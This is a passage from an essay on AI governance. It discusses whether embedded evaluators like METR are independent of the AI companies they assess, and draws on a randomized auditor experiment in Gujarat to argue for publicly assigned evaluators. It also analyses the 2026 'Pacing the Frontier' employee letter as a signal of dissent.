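An embedded evaluator works beside the company's researchers every day, so she faces many of the same social pressures as an employee. Gyges argued that METR had never been independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that professional rules would normally disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. He also thought METR had too few staff, and noted that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

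METR's dispute with Anthropic over the threshold is good evidence against the strongest version of this charge, but it doesn't rule out a milder influence on which questions METR asks or how it reads ambiguous results. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was speaking for herself, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with a published standard. Without such a standard, two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and the company could invite back whichever it preferred.

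Companies can also hire an evaluator's staff or buy the whole organization. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which could limit the movement of individuals.

A field experiment in India suggests a stronger remedy. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues had auditors assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked by other inspectors, who repeated some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting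 Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and that the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed. An AI model's intentions are also much harder to measure than smoke. Even so, a public body could collect a fee from every large developer, choose the evaluators and have a second team repeat part of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

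### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees asking for tools to slow automated AI development, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and later reached 1,386. A joint statement makes speaking out less risky for each signer. If a company were willing to dismiss five people as a warning, five signers would all lose their jobs, but each of 1,000 signers would face a 0.5% risk of dismissal.

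A letter can also show worried employees how many colleagues agree with them. If 40% of a group are privately alarmed but nobody speaks, each of them may think she is almost alone. Organizers can make signing safer still by keeping the names secret until they have, say, 500. American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but generally not over whether their employer's product endangers the public.

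The letter is hard to read as dissent because employers endorsed it. Their support made signing safer, which probably attracted people who would never have opposed their managers, and some may have signed to please those managers. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would speak against their company's wishes. The request also suited companies that were willing to slow down only if their competitors did. In 2024, a smaller group of roughly 200 Google DeepMind employees did go against their employer's wishes by asking it to give up its military contracts.

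Endorsement still has practical value. An Anthropic or OpenAI researcher who objects to a rushed training run can now quote a demand that more than a thousand people in her industry made publicly, and her managers would find it awkward to call her disloyal for repeating it.
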